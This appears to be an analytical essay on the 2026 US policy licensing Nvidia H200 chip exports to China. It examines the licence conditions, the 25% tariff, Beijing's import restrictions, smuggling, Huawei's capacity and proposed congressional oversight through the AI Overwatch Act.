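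The official terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January without a period for public comment. BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but only for applications that meet these conditions:

| Term | What the official text requires |
|---|---|
| Speed | Total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 |
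| Memory | Total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second |
| Volume | Exports to China and Macau of at most half the computing power that US customers have received in the same product |
| Supply | No delay to US orders, and no use of foundry capacity that US users need |
| Customers | No military or weapons use; the buyer screens remote users, and the exporter gives BIS a list of the Chinese ones |
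| Testing | An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment, in the United States |
| Payment | Nothing in this rule; a separate proclamation sets a 25% import tariff |

BIS drew the speed limit just above AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well under it and the B200 far over.

The volume cap is looser than it sounds because BIS compares exports to China with all shipments to American customers since the product's launch, rather than one year's sales. If Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers since 2024, the cap would allow it to send 600,000 to China in a single month. The supply condition is stricter, at least on paper. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so when Blackwells are scarce, an exporter should find it hard to certify that making H200s for China doesn't use capacity needed to make better chips for American customers.

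Some of the customer conditions would be very hard to check. If the buyer runs a cloud service, the exporter has to verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. It is not clear how Nvidia would prove which chips a published model was trained on.

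The laboratory must have no stake in the sale and must choose its own sample of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release described the tests as covering "performance and security", but the regulation lists only speed, memory and the connections between chips. A chip can pass by being no faster than Nvidia claimed, so a Chinese buyer cannot learn from the result whether it contains a backdoor.

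The policy also applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, although US officials could visit that data centre much more easily than one in Shanghai.

### The 25% payment

Early accounts of the payment were vague. The Council on Foreign Relations described it as 25% of the revenue, collected as a tax, while an analysis on the legal news service JD Supra called it a fee. It turned out to be a tariff. The proclamation of 14 January, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), puts a 25% duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. The duty therefore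 applies mainly to chips passing through the country, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. The main text of the proclamation mentions neither China nor the H200.

The testing rule allows the United States to collect the tariff. H200s come from Taiwan and would normally have no reason to stop in the United States on the way to China, but the rule requires them to go through an American laboratory, and the tariff applies when they arrive. Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out that refund. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose such a roundabout method.

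A tariff also raises a different amount from a share of revenue, because customs officers apply it to the declared import value. If Nvidia imported a chip at $20,000 and sold it for $30,000, a 25% tariff would raise $5,000, while a 25% share of revenue would raise $7,500.

### What happened to the chips

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The buyers also needed Beijing's permission. Before the BIS rule took effect, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to a headline cited in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

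Beijing relented slightly in the summer. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, another Reuters story, cites a July report that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference (running models already trained). In August Nvidia still put its revenue from Chinese data centres at near zero and told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the Chinese government was restricting sales Washington had licensed.

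The August figure is now out of date. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* warns that this total covers the whole Hopper family, including the H20, and that Nvidia gave no separate figure for the H200. At $35,000 per chip, the price implied by the Lui purchase order, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, roughly half the median estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024.

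Reuters' sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at the same price that many chips would be worth $21 billion, nearly nine times the sales Nvidia reported. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the two people who gave Reuters the figure were wrong.

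On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or for how long. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director, who is under US investigation over possible help to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang denies giving her confidential information, and Beijing calls the spying allegations unfounded. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after announcing his resignation, at Trump's behest, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

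Nvidia may have had few H200 sales to China left to lose when it stopped shipping, so the halt may not reflect a change of view, despite the change of leadership. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

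### The arguments for selling

Jensen Huang's first principle in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He argues that banning sales to China leaves a market he put at $50 billion to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which then use the money and experience to compete elsewhere. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

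Software is central to the open-market argument. Chinese developers who learn CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, write code that runs best on Nvidia's chips, and the more of it they write, the harder it is for them to switch to Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a broader version of the argument in January, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

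Defenders also expect lawful sales to fund research and weaken smuggling, since a company that can buy a chip with a warranty has less reason to buy a smuggled one. Licensed buyers are on file and can get proper support for their machines. A smuggled chip may be repaired in Shenzhen without Nvidia or BIS knowing it is in China.

### The arguments against

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the plan to make China dependent can't work. In January he wrote that China was determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another", and that selling it chips in the meantime only gave it a big boost. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use those chips, so Amodei has a commercial interest too, though his argument doesn't depend on it.

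The size of the boost is easy to estimate. One company with 10,000 H200s, at the efficiency assumed for the earlier calculations, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 25 million seconds, or under ten months

Several companies now have about that many. The remote-access rule makes these sales awkward for the administration. BIS won't let an unlicensed data centre in Norway rent more than 757 H100s to Chinese customers, yet it approved the sale of far larger clusters to companies in China, where it is less likely to find out how they are used.

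In Congress, the main objection is military. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the December hearing that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Supporters of the sales can answer that the January rule excludes military users, but the exclusion relies on the exporter's certificate and the buyer's own screening, and BIS can visit a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. No reporting has traced a licensed chip to a military laboratory, but this is weak reassurance because there have been so few deliveries and so little inspection.

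### Did lawful sales reduce smuggling?

Huang conceded to the senators that smuggling continued, but prices are more informative. By the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. If lawful chips had been plentiful, that price should have fallen towards what a licensed buyer pays. But few lawful chips had arrived, demand for AI had grown, and the American crackdown on smuggling was probably raising prices. The rise therefore doesn't refute the claim that lawful sales weaken smuggling, though it does show that a US licence has no effect on the unofficial market if the chips stay in a Hong Kong warehouse.

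At those prices, lawful sales could even feed the unofficial market. Suppose that a licensed server costs $350,000, which is the Lui price plus 25%. A buyer that resold 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers, would make

1,250 × ($900,000 − $350,000) ≈ $690 million

Alibaba presumably needs its chips too much to do that, but a smaller approved buyer might be tempted. Reuters' sources also said small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. They didn't say where those chips came from, but the stockpile in Hong Kong is an obvious candidate.

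H200 sales also wouldn't satisfy everyone who now buys from smugglers. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the policy excludes, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan each. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" of Blackwell hardware in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the method is sound, it suggests that Chinese developers wanted and obtained better chips than the H200. It doesn't establish that anyone smuggled them, because a Blackwell in Shenzhen would presumably leave the same fingerprint as one rented in Malaysia.

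### Does refusal help Huawei?

Huawei's chips are not hopelessly behind on paper. The roadmap it published in September 2025 gives its Ascend 910C 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

TPP = 800 × 16 = 12,800

or about four-fifths of the H200's. The 910C reads its memory at two-thirds of the H200's speed. Nvidia's software widens the gap in practice, and Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200's capabilities.

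Quantity seems to be the bigger problem. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the 910C, in 2026. It is unclear whether Huawei met that target, but even if it did, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would match that year's planned 910C output.

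This weakens Huang's argument in the short run. A company that already sells every chip it can make gains few extra sales when Nvidia leaves the market, although it may be able to charge more. Chinese purchasing rules weaken the argument further. Beijing lets in H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steers companies towards domestic processors for inference. State-funded data centres have to use Chinese chips. The H200s that enter under these rules mostly fill a gap that Huawei can't fill yet, which is close to what Amodei predicted.

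Huang's argument is stronger over the long run. Huawei needs large, certain orders to justify new factories, and customers who have to use its chips will help it find the faults in its software. A ban gives it such customers, but so do Beijing's own rules, which Washington can't repeal. Huang's argument would be stronger still if Chinese companies were free to choose, because their huge orders for the RTX Pro 5500 suggest they still want Nvidia's products.

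### Software and dependence

Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's: hook China first, and have power over it afterwards. American officials have described this aim quite openly, and few buyers would accept such terms knowing that. The Chinese government therefore has good reason to limit purchases of Nvidia's chips.

Dependence on CUDA also doesn't require lawful sales. A developer with a smuggled H100, a rented B200 or a gaming card uses the same software, much of which anyone can download. Lawful sales deepen that dependence only if they increase the total number of Nvidia chips in use or last long enough for companies to plan around them. A single quarter of deliveries is far too short to show whether they would. The sudden halt probably taught Chinese engineers not to rely on Nvidia chips, because a company that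 had planned around the H200 learned from an earnings call that no more were coming.

Kress's statement about the halt covered shipments but didn't address service. If Nvidia keeps repairing and updating the 70,000 or so chips it apparently delivered, that work will be a fair test of the argument that support gives a vendor useful knowledge about its customers. Nobody has yet published anything about what Nvidia or BIS has learned from these customers.

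### Paying for research

The claim that Chinese sales fund American research looks weak at present. In the quarter it reported in August, Nvidia's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $96.2 billion, with almost no data-centre sales to China. It reported an adjusted operating profit of $64 billion after paying for all its research. Another $2.4 billion of sales would not have changed what research it could afford.

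Nvidia also has other customers for its chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress said it would not affect total revenue, because demand for Nvidia's newest chips already exceeds supply. If she is right, refusing Chinese orders costs Nvidia very little for now, and a chip made for China may displace one for another customer, which the supply condition in the January rule is meant to prevent. The research argument could become stronger if demand elsewhere collapsed, and it may already apply better to AMD, which earns much less from AI.

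### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS did not need Congress's approval to change its H200 policy in January. The AI Overwatch Act, which the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsor in the Senate, would give Congress a say in such changes. According to The Standard, the bill could make it harder for future administrations to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales to China. Brian Mast introduced a House version in December 2025. It would give congressional committees 30 days to review a licence for advanced chips going to China or another adversary, much as they review large arms sales.

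Congress would still find it hard to block a sale the president wanted, because he could veto its resolution and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Act would therefore be better at delaying and publicising sales than at preventing them. The publicity would be useful in itself, because an administration would have to explain, before the chips left the country, why the buyer needed that many.

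The White House has negotiated over the bill without endorsing it. According to The Korea Times, Mast said in November that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. The bill's best chance of passing in 2026, like the Chip Security Act's, is as part of the annual defence bill.

Defenders of wide sale could reasonably object that foreign customers will not rely on a supplier whose licences depend on Congress. But a slower process might be steadier than the current one, which customers can't rely on either. In the 20 months before December 2026, Washington blocked the H20, allowed it again and then allowed the H200, all without a vote in Congress.

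### Nvidia's "appropriate limits"

On 30 November, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. In the same announcement, it said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set "appropriate limits" on exports to countries of concern, including which chips it could export and how many. The Standard called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

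The shift on sales to China is smaller than it sounds. The January rule already limited the type and quantity of chips, and Nvidia had welcomed the policy behind it. Huang had talked about balancing national security against the freedom to compete since at least December 2025. The day after the announcement, he still told House members that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that within some boundaries America was stronger when its companies "compete — and win". Nvidia has not proposed a number or named a chip that it would agree not to sell. It has softened its earlier position, though, since it once asked for permission to sell Blackwells to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

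Nvidia's real change in position is on remote access. In July it warned that the Remote Access Security Act could have a material impact on its business, and it reportedly lobbied hard against such curbs. According to Business Standard, it now says that it will apply the new BIS rules worldwide and that it supports legislation to give them a firm legal basis. Renting to Chinese companies abroad was probably worth much more to Nvidia than the licensed H200s were, so the concession is costly, even if Nvidia had little choice while under investigation by three House committees.

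Accepting limits on sales to China costs Nvidia almost nothing while Beijing is turning the chips away. If China allowed H200 imports next year, Nvidia would have to decide whether to apply for new licences and how many chips to ask for.
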